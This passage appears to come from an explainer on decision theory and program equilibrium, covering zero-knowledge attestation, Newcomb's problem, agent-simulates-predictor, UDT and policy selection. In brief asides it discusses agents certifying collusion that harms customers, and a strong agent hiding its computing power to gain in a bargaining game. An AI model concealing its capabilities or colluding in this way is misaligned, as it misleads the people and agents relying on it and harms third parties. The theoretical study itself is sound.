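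An agent's author may want to keep its code private but still prove that it will cooperate. One option is to check the code inside protected hardware. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) describes a small checker that runs in a trusted execution environment and confirms that a private program contains the safeguards a policy requires. Banks could use this to calculate a person's credit score from the banks' combined data while keeping the scoring method secret.

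Zero-knowledge proofs can do this without special hardware. They convince a reader that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. A simple one shows that someone knows a secret number *x*. Everyone knows two numbers, *g* and *h* = *g*ˣ, in a kind of arithmetic where working out *x* from *h* would take impossibly long. The person proving it, Alice, repeats these steps with Bob:

1. Alice picks a random number *r* and sends Bob *a* = *g*ʳ.
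2. Bob tosses a coin and asks for either *r* or *r* + *x*.
3. Alice sends a number *s*. Bob checks that *g*ˢ = *a* if he asked for *r*, or that *g*ˢ = *a* × *h* if he asked for *r* + *x*.

If Alice can answer both questions, she can subtract one answer from the other to get *x*. Someone who doesn't know *x* can therefore prepare for only one question, and fails half the rounds on average. The chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Bob learns nothing about *x*, because in each round he sees either *r* or *r* + *x* but never both, and each on its own is a random number.

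Cryptographers have extended this method to any statement that a program could check if it knew the secret. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, use it for auctions, sales and similar procedures. They retell how Goethe left a secret minimum price for a manuscript with his lawyer, so that his publisher would have to bid without knowing it. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

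In their scheme, the seller needs no lawyer. The seller first publishes a string of numbers that fixes the rules of the sale without revealing them, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the rules have certain properties, such as giving buyers no reason to lie. After the buyer bids, the seller announces the result and proves that it follows from the hidden rules. Canetti and colleagues make two demands of the scheme:

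- A buyer who sees the messages from two sales with different rules but the same bids and result can guess which is which with a probability of at most ½ + ε, where ε is tiny.
- A seller who breaks the rules fails verification with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

Both guarantees assume that nobody has enough computing power to solve certain problems, such as factoring very large numbers.

A program's author could use the same steps to commit to a hidden program, prove that it cooperates whenever a public test passes, and later prove that its move came from that program. The last proof serves as attestation, but only after the move. If the author cheats, the other player may already have cooperated by the time it notices that the proof is missing.

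### Promises that others check afterwards

Detecting a broken promise late may be enough if the penalty is large enough. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma leaves a deposit worth 3 points with a third party and loses it by defecting. Against a cooperator, defecting then yields 5 − 3 = 2 points, while cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − 3 = −2 points, while cooperating yields 0. Cooperating is then better either way, and neither player has to read the other's code. If the third party notices only half of all defections, the deposit must be worth more than 4 points.

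*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what the players do. The simplest is a promise not to take a particular action. The paper also considers promises to let the result of a harmless substitute game determine what happens in the real one.

In their example, two countries dispute part of a seaway. Each can claim it by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. They agree to write their choices on paper instead and to follow a lottery that depends on what they wrote. If only the first country writes "navy", for example, the lottery gives the entire seaway to the first country with probability two thirds and to the second with probability one third. Having all of it is worth 8 points and having none is worth −1, so the first country averages 5 points and the second 2.

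| Choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **First sends navy, second announces** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Both send navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries have the same incentives as before. If they make the same choices, neither can end up worse off on average. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last row, which doesn't fit this formula. The countries could reach −4 by tossing a fair coin between war and joint control.)

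Observers can see whether each country follows the lottery, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce the agreement. Nobody needs to understand how either government makes decisions, so this method suits agents that nobody can read. But it needs an outside enforcer and works only for promises about visible actions. A promise to cooperate if the other side's code passes some test would also require observers to know whether the code had passed.

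### Threats and collusion

An agent that can certify a fair offer can also certify an unfair one, such as the bargain in which it cooperates only half the time and averages 4 points while its opponent averages 1.5. If it also proves that it will defect against an opponent that refuses, the opponent does best by accepting. Without the certificate, the opponent could hold out for equal terms, since the first agent would also gain by agreeing to them.

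People outside the agreement can lose as well. Two sellers could use certificates to show each other that neither will cut its prices. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforceable contracts can support threats and harmful coordination, and suggest requiring approval or public disclosure for some contracts. The checker can't distinguish harmful agreements from harmless ones, because a proof that two sellers will keep their agreement is just as valid when the agreement is to overcharge customers.

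## Why can more computing power leave an agent worse off?

A complex agent can lose a deal because others can't work out what it will do. A powerful agent can also lose by being predictable. If it always computes its opponent's move and then picks the best reply, a much weaker opponent may foresee this and take advantage of it. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly studied this problem through variations on a puzzle about two boxes.

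### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor that is nearly always right has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to one-box. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969.

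The case for two-boxing is that the contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. But one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million, which is the case for one-boxing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. One-boxers average more as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

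DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, poses much the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that such situations arise whenever others know something about how an agent decides. Their example is an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers match the move they predict, then with Axelrod's payoffs the agent averages 2.7 points by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting.

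### A weak predictor and a strong agent

In 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem now called agent simulates predictor. The predictor has limited computing power. It understands the agent's decision rule and knows how much computing the agent can do, but it can't run the agent in detail. The agent can run the predictor's entire program. Events then unfold as follows:

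1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what is in the opaque box.
2. It treats that result as fixed. If the box is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing.
3. Two-boxing is better in both cases, so the agent two-boxes.
4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without knowing how the simulation comes out. It therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
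5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

A one-line program that always takes only the opaque box would get $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily tell what it will do.

Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier prisoner's dilemma examples of the same difficulty. Suppose an agent has enough computing power to run DupocBot's whole search. It learns DupocBot's move and picks the best reply, which is to defect whatever that move is. DupocBot therefore finds no proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects too. Each gets 1 point, while CooperateBot, which computes nothing, gets 3 points against a DupocBot with a large enough search limit.

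Drescher aimed the problem at updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT chooses a policy, meaning a rule that specifies an action for every possible observation, and sticks to it whatever it observes. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the advantage with a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict the agent from its source code considers releasing a computer virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that waits for the virus and then minimises its losses gets blackmailed because it will pay, whereas an agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the threat.

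Ignoring observations doesn't help in Drescher's problem, because the agent learns what the box holds by calculation. Under UDT, the agent doesn't let observations change its policy, but it still chooses that policy using everything it can compute, including the prediction.

### The proof-based version

Vladimir Slepnev, who later proved that two FairBots cooperate, formalized the problem in 2011. His agent examines every proof up to length *M* and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor examines proofs only up to a much smaller length *N*. To compensate, it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent.

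The predictor can reason that the agent has time to trace the predictor's calculations, so the agent will prove that the opaque box holds some amount *X*. The agent will then prove that one-boxing yields *X* and two-boxing yields *X* + 1,000. It would one-box only if it had also proved that one-boxing yields more than *X* + 1,000. But if the agent did one-box, its proof system could confirm that by tracing the agent's own steps, and would then prove two different payoffs for the same action. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent must two-box. This argument is short because it doesn't follow the agent's search in detail.

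*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes the general pattern as a contest between a side with stronger axioms and a side with stronger powers of deduction. The result changes when the agent and predictor swap these advantages. In the table, an unlimited search uses an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. Set theory means the standard axioms of mathematics, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. In both arrangements, the agent checks the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action it can prove leads to one of them.

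| | Agent simulates predictor | Agent trusts predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's search** | Peano arithmetic, unlimited | Set theory, limited length |
| **Predictor's search** | Set theory, limited length | Peano arithmetic, unlimited |
| **Agent's choice** | Both boxes | Opaque box only |
| **Agent's payoff** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the first arrangement, the predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace it and prove whether the box is full. The agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can confirm this with a short proof in set theory, so it leaves the box empty.

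In the second arrangement, the agent's search is the finite one, so the predictor can trace it and always predicts the agent's action correctly. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, but its set theory proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent therefore has a short proof that the opaque box is full exactly when it one-boxes. It concludes that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so it one-boxes. It earns a thousand times as much as the agent in the first arrangement, even though it can deduce far less.

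The first agent misjudges the action it doesn't take. It proves "if I one-box, I get nothing" from the fact that the box is empty. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Since the agent doesn't one-box, "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000" is also true, but the agent has no proof of it. So it compares its options using whichever true statement it happens to prove.

### A game for ten dollars

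Soares and Fallenstein use a two-player form of the problem that needs no boxes or special axioms. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human, while the human knows only that the agent is very good at predicting people.

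| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| **7** | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| **9** | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| **10** | Any number | $10 or nothing | Nothing |

If the human writes any number below 10, the agent does best by writing exactly what is left. The human can work this out without knowing anything else about the agent, so the human writes 9. Writing 10 would be risky, because the agent would get nothing no matter what it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.

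Soares and Fallenstein suggest that being unable to predict the agent almost seems to give the human an "epistemic high ground". Two equally powerful agents would presumably settle on $5 each. The human's plan depends on judging the agent correctly. Suppose the agent makes best replies with probability *p* and otherwise always writes 5. Writing 9 then earns the human 9*p* dollars on average, while writing 5 earns $5 for certain, so 9 is better only if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

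*Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* sets the same game in an evolving population. At first, everyone is a simulator who splits the money evenly with other simulators but makes the best reply to anyone with a fixed demand. Then a few newcomers join who always write 9. If the newcomers' share of the population is *s*, they average 9(1 − *s*) dollars a game, because they get $9 against each simulator and nothing against one another. The simulators average 5(1 − *s*) + *s*. The newcomers do better than the simulators until they make up 80% of the population, at which point everyone averages $1.80 a game instead of $5.

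If the original population had consisted of simple programs that always write 5, the newcomers would have got nothing from anybody and died out.

### Playing Chicken with an omniscient opponent

In the ten-dollar game, both players end up with nothing if each demands too much and neither gives way. In Chicken, which has a similar structure, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. The table ranks the outcomes for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the agent's rank first.

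| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other driver knows that the agent will correctly predict their choice and make the best reply, they can safely go straight, because the agent will swerve. Going straight against a driver who couldn't make this prediction would risk a crash.

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Steven Brams analysed this problem in games between a person and an omniscient being. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* considers all 78 structurally different games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, an omniscient player ends up with an inferior outcome while the opponent gets its best one. This happens only if the opponent knows that the player is omniscient.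 In two more games, the opponent does better than the omniscient player but gets only its second-best outcome. Both players would prefer a different outcome, but the player's omniscience prevents them from reaching it.

In these games, predicting the opponent's choice has the same effect as moving second, even if both players act at the same moment, because the agent reasons from the opponent's choice to its own. This is a disadvantage in Chicken, which favours whoever commits first, but an advantage in games that favour the second player. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ, so an agent that can simulate its opponent wins every time. Extra computing power is therefore an advantage when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess, and may be a handicap when both sides want to avoid the same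 disaster.

Brams thought that changing the rules could resolve the paradox. In his theory of moves, the players' initial choices only set a starting point, and the players can then take turns changing their choices. A person who started by going straight could no longer count on the game ending there. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that there is no resolution for normal games, in which each player chooses once. These positions are compatible because Brams's solution changes the game, so a program that must submit a single action can't use it.

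### When the predictor runs out of time

In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for *N* steps instead of reasoning about it abstractly. If the agent reaches a decision in that time, the predictor fills the opaque box only if the decision is to one-box. If not, it assumes that the agent will two-box and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that takes longer than *N* steps and then one-boxes therefore gets nothing.

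A program that one-boxes immediately gets the million, while an agent that tries to prove that one-boxing is best may not finish in time. Any proof about the game has to describe the predictor's program, which contains the number *N*. If *N* is about a trillion and its digits follow no pattern, writing it takes about 40 binary digits, so the proof must be longer than that. There are about two trillion strings of up to 40 binary digits, so an agent that searches through all strings in order of length will use up its *N* steps before it reaches a proof long enough to contain *N*.

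The agent can succeed if *N* is enormous but has a short definition. *A model of UDT without proof limits* describes an agent that first looks for a proof of what each of its actions would lead to. If the longest of these proofs has length *L*, the agent then searches through further proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10*ᴸ*, which could take on the order of 10 to the power of 10*ᴸ* steps. An adaptation of this agent can solve the limited predictor problem when *N* is even larger than that number of steps. The predictor's program can define such an *N* in a few characters by stacking exponents. No physical computer could run this predictor, so the solution is theoretical.

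The problem here is how long the agent takes to reason. If an imaginary device answered its mathematical questions instantly, the same agent would finish early and get the million. A better search could also help, because the calculation about two trillion strings applies only to an agent that tries them all in order.

### Is the problem fair?

Some critics consider the agent simulates predictor problem ill-posed. They argue that a predictor should respond only to what an agent would do in each situation, not to how it decides, since otherwise, for any decision theory, one could construct a problem where it does badly. For example, a predictor could pay only agents whose code contains no loops. Drescher's predictor does examine how the agent decides, but only to find out what it will do, and it would reward any agent whose one-boxing it could predict. The objection has more force against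 the limited predictor problem, where two agents that both one-box can get different amounts because one is slower.

The predictor can foresee the agent's choice even if the agent treats the prediction as independent of that choice. Others see a contradiction here, but nothing inconsistent happens when the predictor expects two-boxing, leaves the box empty and turns out to be right. If there is a mistake, it is in how the agent reasons about the option it rejects.

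A more technical objection is that Slepnev's predictor has an extra axiom, stating that the agent's proof system is consistent, and the agent can't have a matching axiom about the predictor. If both had one, each could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both systems would be inconsistent. Without the extra axiom, the predictor would find no proof of what the agent does, so it is weaker than the agent only in computing power. In the version with set theory, the agent also can't prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are sound. Arguably, an agent with so little reason to trust the predictor is right to two-box. These objections limit the formal results, but they don't apply to the ten-dollar game, in which the human needs only a rough idea of how the agent decides.

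Defenders of two-boxing can accept the whole set-up and still deny that the agent makes a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that it sometimes pays to be irrational. On this view, the agent with the empty box made the better of its two choices, and the one-boxer's million is a reward for being a different type of agent. Schwarz also questions why theories in the same family as UDT ask an agent to imagine its own algorithm producing a different output, which is mathematically impossible. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option", which is possible. In Drescher's problem, an agent that reasoned this way could compare itself with predictable one-boxers, who find the box full.

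Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. Their blackmail case suggests that computing power is only one cause of this problem, because an agent that simply observes the virus and then minimises its losses invites the threat just as surely. Their view is more useful to a programmer whose code others will read, because the programmer chooses before the predictor does and can compare what whole programs earn. By that comparison, $1,000 is a bad result even if two-boxing is the best reply to an empty box.

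### Which part is the handicap?

Computing power alone doesn't harm the agent. A supercomputer that always one-boxes, or always writes 5, does as well as a pocket calculator with the same rule. The next table shows how a powerful agent's payoff depends on what it does and what the other side expects. "Best reply" means the agent simulates the other side and responds to the result. "Fixed rule" means it one-boxes or writes 5 without using what it could compute.

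| What the agent does | What the other side expects | Ten-dollar game | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best reply** | Best reply | $1 | $1,000 |
| **Best reply** | Fixed rule | $5 | $1,001,000 |
| **Fixed rule** | Best reply | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Fixed rule** | Fixed rule | $5 | $1,000,000 |

Making the best reply earns at least as much as following the fixed rule, whatever the other side expects. This is the two-boxer's argument, and it is correct as long as those expectations don't depend on what the agent does. But if the other side can read the agent's code well enough to predict its actions, the expectations will be right, so only the first and last rows can occur, and the fixed rule is far better.

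Hiding its computing power helps an agent in the ten-dollar game, because a human who takes it for an ordinary player will probably write 5. Hiding the power doesn't help in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem if the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't prove that the agent will one-box. In the ten-dollar game, it also isn't enough for the agent to decide privately not to use its power. If the human still expects a best reply and writes 9 , and the agent writes 5, both get nothing.

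Predicting others can even support cooperation if the agent copies the move it predicts instead of making its best reply to it. Brams calculated how accurate the predictions must be to make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player whose opponent predicts its move with accuracy *p* and copies the predicted move averages 3*p* by cooperating and 5 − 4*p* by defecting, so cooperating is better for the player if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. An opponent that made its best reply would always defect, so the player would have no reason to cooperate.

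The stronger agent is therefore worse off because it predictably treats the other side's move as fixed and makes the best reply to it. It can keep all its computing power and avoid the loss if it chooses its action without relying on the simulation and the weaker side can verify this.

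## How can a stronger agent make itself predictable to a weaker one?

A one-line program that always takes only the opaque box does well in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, because the weaker predictor can foresee its choice. It is harder to design an agent that can think at length about other problems and still make choices that a weaker predictor can foresee when it matters.

Three remedies have attracted the most attention. A strong reasoner can limit itself to weaker axioms, decide before working out what the predictor does, or spend a short time choosing a policy and then stick to it. The third is the most developed, but it depends on a time limit that nobody knows how to set in general.

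### Reasoning in a weaker system

A stronger agent can have stronger axioms as well as more computing power. Suppose agent A reasons in a theory T₁ and agent B in a theory T₂, and T₁ proves that T₂ is sound. Then B can't prove that T₁ is sound. If it could, T₂ would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory. So B may know that A acts on whatever T₁ proves and still be unable to rely on A's conclusions.

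A can avoid this problem by doing any reasoning that it wants B to rely on in a weaker theory T₃, which T₂ proves sound. For example, T₃ could be Peano arithmetic, T₂ could add the assumption that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, and T₁ could add the same assumption about T₂. B also has to know that A has switched to T₃. It can check this by simulating A, provided that A switches early enough for the simulation to reach that point. A can then reason for as long as it likes, because B knows that whatever A proves in T₃ is true.

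In agent simulates predictor, the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the greater computing power, so the predictor is the one that restricts its reasoning. If the predictor wants the agent to one-box, events can unfold like this:

1. The predictor commits itself to a weak theory that the agent knows is sound.
2. The agent simulates the predictor as far as this commitment and concludes that the prediction will be correct.
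3. The agent therefore expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes.
4. The predictor simulates the agent, finds that it one-boxes, and fills the box.

The weak theory hardly limits the predictor, because predicting that a program will repeat what it did in a simulation takes very little logic. If the commitment takes 1,000 steps and the agent decides after 5,000, a predictor that can run a million steps can simulate the agent's whole decision. The agent runs only the opening part of the predictor's program, so the simulations don't nest forever.

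However, the agent has to stop there. If it runs the predictor to the end, it learns what is in the box and faces the original problem again. It can leave its extra computing power unused, but the proposal doesn't explain what would make it do so. The predictor also has to cooperate by using only axioms that the agent can prove sound. If it doesn't, the agent can one-box only by judging that the predictor's reasoning is probably sound. An agent that wrongly doubts this will two-box, though it is arguably unfair to expect good results from an agent with false beliefs. Even an imaginary device that settles mathematical questions at once doesn't remove the need for trust. In *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, an agent with such a device still two-boxes when its axioms can't prove the predictor's system sound.

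Restricting itself to weaker axioms can also help an agent that designs its own successors and wants to prove that each one reasons soundly. Let level 0 be Peano arithmetic, and let each higher level add the assumption that all the levels below it are sound. If these theories are consistent, none can prove its own soundness, so each successor must use a lower level than the last. An agent at level 100 can therefore have at most 100 successors in a row. But there are also infinite levels. An agent at the first of these, just above all the finite levels, can give its next successor any finite level, such as a trillion. At higher infinite levels, an agent can put off choosing a finite level for as long as it wants.

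These agents can also leave notes for their successors. If an agent checks a note at level 40, every successor above level 40 can use it without repeating the proof. Results that aren't about agents, such as facts of arithmetic, can often be labeled 0 and stay usable until almost the end. But no successor can use a note to establish that its own reasoning is sound, because the agent would have to check that claim at a higher level than the successor's.

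### Deciding before the simulation finishes

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir Nesov, 2012) limits what the agent can prove before it acts, without changing its axioms. In what Nesov calls the diagonal step, the agent looks for a proof of a particular statement. If it finds one, it acts to make the statement false, as AntiBot does. If the agent's proof system is sound, it never finds the proof and so never has to take that action.

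The agent can use this step to avoid misleading proofs about its own options, such as a proof of "if I one-box, I get nothing" when that is true only because it two-boxes. Suppose that the proofs it ought to use, which show that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, are at most *L* characters long. A misleading proof no longer than that would contradict the useful one about one-boxing, and the two could be combined into a proof, only slightly longer than 2*L*, that the agent doesn't one-box. So the agent checks all proofs up to that length, and if one shows that it won't take some action, it takes that action. A sound system therefore contains no misleading proof of *L* characters or fewer.

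A reader of Nesov's article objected that this limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could also lengthen the useful proofs. Nesov agreed that this was possible. The method needs a value of *L* that still holds after the programmer writes the larger limit into the agent.

In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent applies the diagonal step to the predictor's conclusion. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and assumes two-boxing if it finds none. The agent takes both boxes if it proves, within its first *M* steps, that the predictor expects it to one-box. Such a proof would mean the predictor had proved something false. If both sides use sound systems, the agent can't find one in those *M* steps, so it still has to consider both possibilities. It may then prove "if I one-box, the predictor expects me to one-box", and it can one-box on that basis.

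Wei Dai doubted that this could work. He argued that if the predictor expects one-boxing, a record of its whole calculation proves this, and an agent that checks every proof up to a large enough length must find that proof. Nesov replied that the agent decides long before reaching it, because *M* is very small compared with what the agent could compute.

Suppose the predictor runs for a billion steps and the agent one-boxes after a million. The agent can't have simulated the predictor in that time, but the predictor may have time to simulate everything the agent did. Turning a simulation into a proof takes even longer. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that the obvious method is to write out the program's memory after every step. If the memory grows by one symbol per step, the proof for a billion steps has about 5 × 10¹⁷ symbols.

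Nesov did not prove that the agent finds the statement it needs that early, and listed as an open problem whether both sides can be shown to one-box. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and thought this problem might defeat the whole approach. Nesov suggested that the agent might treat all kinds of facts this way, as long as it could still prove what would follow from each action. But nobody has shown that an agent can do this for many facts at once.

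### Choosing a policy early

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has the agent handle every decision in the same way, whether or not it involves a predictor. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. The algorithm works like a betting market in which traders profit from mistakes in the prices, so its probabilities improve as it runs. Let P*ₙ* stand for its probabilities after *n* stages. The agent then takes three steps:

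1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of stages, *f*(*n*), such as log *n*.
2. It uses these early probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy here is a program that takes P*ₙ* as its input and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor to stage *n*, gives P*ₙ* to the policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

The agent can still use its computing power, because a policy can depend on the later probabilities to any degree, from "always one-box", which ignores them, to "take whichever action now looks best", which relies on them completely. For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski suggests a policy that cooperates with a slightly higher probability than P*ₙ* assigns to the opponent cooperating.

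In agent simulates predictor, the predictor runs its own inductor for *g*(*n*) stages. Suppose *n* is a million, *g*(*n*) is 1,000 and *f*(*n*) is 20, which is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million. At stage 20, the agent doesn't know whether the opaque box is full. If its beliefs are sensible by then, it expects the predictor to repeat this short deliberation and respond to the resulting policy. A policy of one-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. By stage one million, the agent knows that the box is full, but it still follows the policy it chose at stage 20 and one-boxes.

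The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to uncertainty. If it fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to one-box, the agent can one-box just over 95% of the time. It then gets the extra $1,000 in nearly 5% of cases, for an average of about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in $10,000 for each percentage point of probability that the agent will one-box, two-boxing 1% of the time gains $10 on average but reduces the amount in the box by $10,000, so the agent does best to one-box every time.

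Asymptotic decision theory, a related approach, has the agent choose among models of how its payoff depends on its action. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* reports that the theory also solves the "agent simulates predictor" problem. Its drawback is that the agent chooses models optimistically. If pressing a button gives the agent an electric shock, there is always a model in which the next press starts a lifetime of rewards, so the agent keeps pressing.

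### How long should the agent deliberate before choosing?

If the early deliberation is too long, the agent learns the information it needed to ignore. If *f*(*n*) were 5,000 in the example, the agent would work out the predictor's 1,000 stages before choosing a policy. It would then two-box, and the predictor would leave the box empty.

In one of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but never running would be worse, so the agent will choose to plant them if it settles on a policy before it knows that it exists. But if its axioms describe it as existing, or it already has sensory data, even the shortest deliberation may come too late.

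If the agent deliberates too briefly, it chooses its policy based on poor beliefs. Suppose someone will ask the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of π is odd, and will pay it $10,000 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid in the odd case. Before computing the digit, the agent expects to gain from a policy of paying. To expect the same gain with the third digit, it would have to choose before it could do easy arithmetic, when it would still take seriously many possibilities that a little calculation would rule out.

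A short deliberation also limits how many policies the agent can compare. If it considers too many before it can judge them accurately, the one that looks best will probably be one it has overrated. Demski therefore lets the list of policies grow slowly as *n* increases.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick", because its success depends on choosing *f* well and the theory provides no guidance on how to do that. The results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, so they don't show that any particular number of stages, such as 20, would be enough. Richard Ngo later suggested using even earlier beliefs, from stage *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how to use the beliefs from stage *f*(*n*). With a million stages and base-2 logarithms, the agent would make that decision after about four stages. The researcher Martín Soto replied that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much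 but give more influence to its least informed beliefs, so the same trade-off remains.

Another of Demski's examples, Troll Bridge, seems to defeat policy selection for any *f* that keeps growing. The agent sometimes tries a policy at random to learn what different policies lead to. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses during one of these experiments. Crossing deliberately is worth 10 points, staying put 5 and being blown up 0. Suppose the agent had an early proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement "crossing leads to 0" has an early proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove the statement outright, and it refuses a bridge it could have crossed safely. Paul Christiano was not convinced that the argument works for a logical inductor, and Demski agreed that it needed more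 careful checking.

### When both agents decide early

Demski's follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, is more pessimistic about agents that meet others like themselves. Early commitment succeeds against a predictor that waits to see which policy the agent chooses. If two agents both want to choose first, each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. In the ten-dollar game, two such agents might each write 9, expecting the other to adapt, and both would get nothing. Demski describes the contest as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing a single action, and the race leaves the agents less time to do it.

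Soto develops this criticism in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Letting an action depend on later information helps an agent respond well in some situations but lets others exploit it elsewhere. The agent has to weigh the benefit against the risk using its early beliefs, and no rule gives the right answer for all beliefs. Two agents that start with different beliefs may therefore choose policies that clash.

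The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn something and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but replied that the earlier self still had to decide how its actions should depend on what it learned. Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would remove the difficulty. As an agent becomes more capable, it can beat a human at Go more easily, but not a copy of itself, and reaching an agreement with an equally capable agent may be more like playing the copy.

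One response to Soto was to give up on part of the problem and let calculations, but not observations, influence the choice of policy. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would still handle many versions of Newcomb's problem correctly, but it would fail the "agent simulates predictor" problem unless it had made a separate commitment in time.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the stronger side gives up | What the weaker side must check | Must the stronger side know that a weaker one relies on it? |
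|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker axioms** | Its strongest axioms, for some of its reasoning | That the weaker theory is sound, and that the stronger side has adopted it | Yes |
| **Diagonal method** | The chance to simulate the predictor before acting | The agent's decision, which it reaches early | Yes, unless the agent can treat all relevant facts in the same way |
| **Policy selection** | The freedom to change its policy after further thought | The early deliberation, and what the chosen policy will do | No, but the deliberation must be short enough for its readers |

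Policy selection is the only one of the three that doesn't require the agent to identify the weaker party first, because the agent treats every problem alike. Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could start by looking for problems like agent simulates predictor and commit itself as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise such problems. With policy selection, the designer still has to guess how weak the predictors will be, because a 20-stage deliberation is short enough for a predictor with 1,000 stages but too long for one with 15.

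The early deliberation can also produce a policy that is hard to read. Demski allows any program as a policy but notes that it would be better if good policies had a legible structure. This matters most when the agent needs a long calculation for some other purpose. Suppose the agent can win a separate prize by reporting the predictor's full calculation. A good policy would one-box and have a separate subroutine simulate the predictor and write the report. The predictor could then confirm, without running the simulation, that it has no effect on the choice of boxes.

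The agent is also bound to its policy permanently. The policy may be sophisticated enough to identify a better one and imitate it, but nothing guarantees this. If the agent thought longer before choosing, it would be less likely to regret its policy, but a weak reader could no longer repeat the deliberation. The agent could attach a certificate showing what the policy will do, if it knew what its readers wanted proved.

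## When does being easy to read cost more than it gains?

A stronger agent can limit itself so that weaker agents can predict it. This gains it cooperation, but it gives up some of what it could otherwise do. Being easy to read can also harm the agent directly, because others may use what they learn against it.

### An illustration of the trade-off

Suppose an agent earns 3 points from meeting a partner that can verify it will cooperate, and 1 point from meeting a partner that can't. If a share *v* of its partners can verify this, the agent averages 3*v* + (1 − *v*) = 1 + 2*v* points per meeting.

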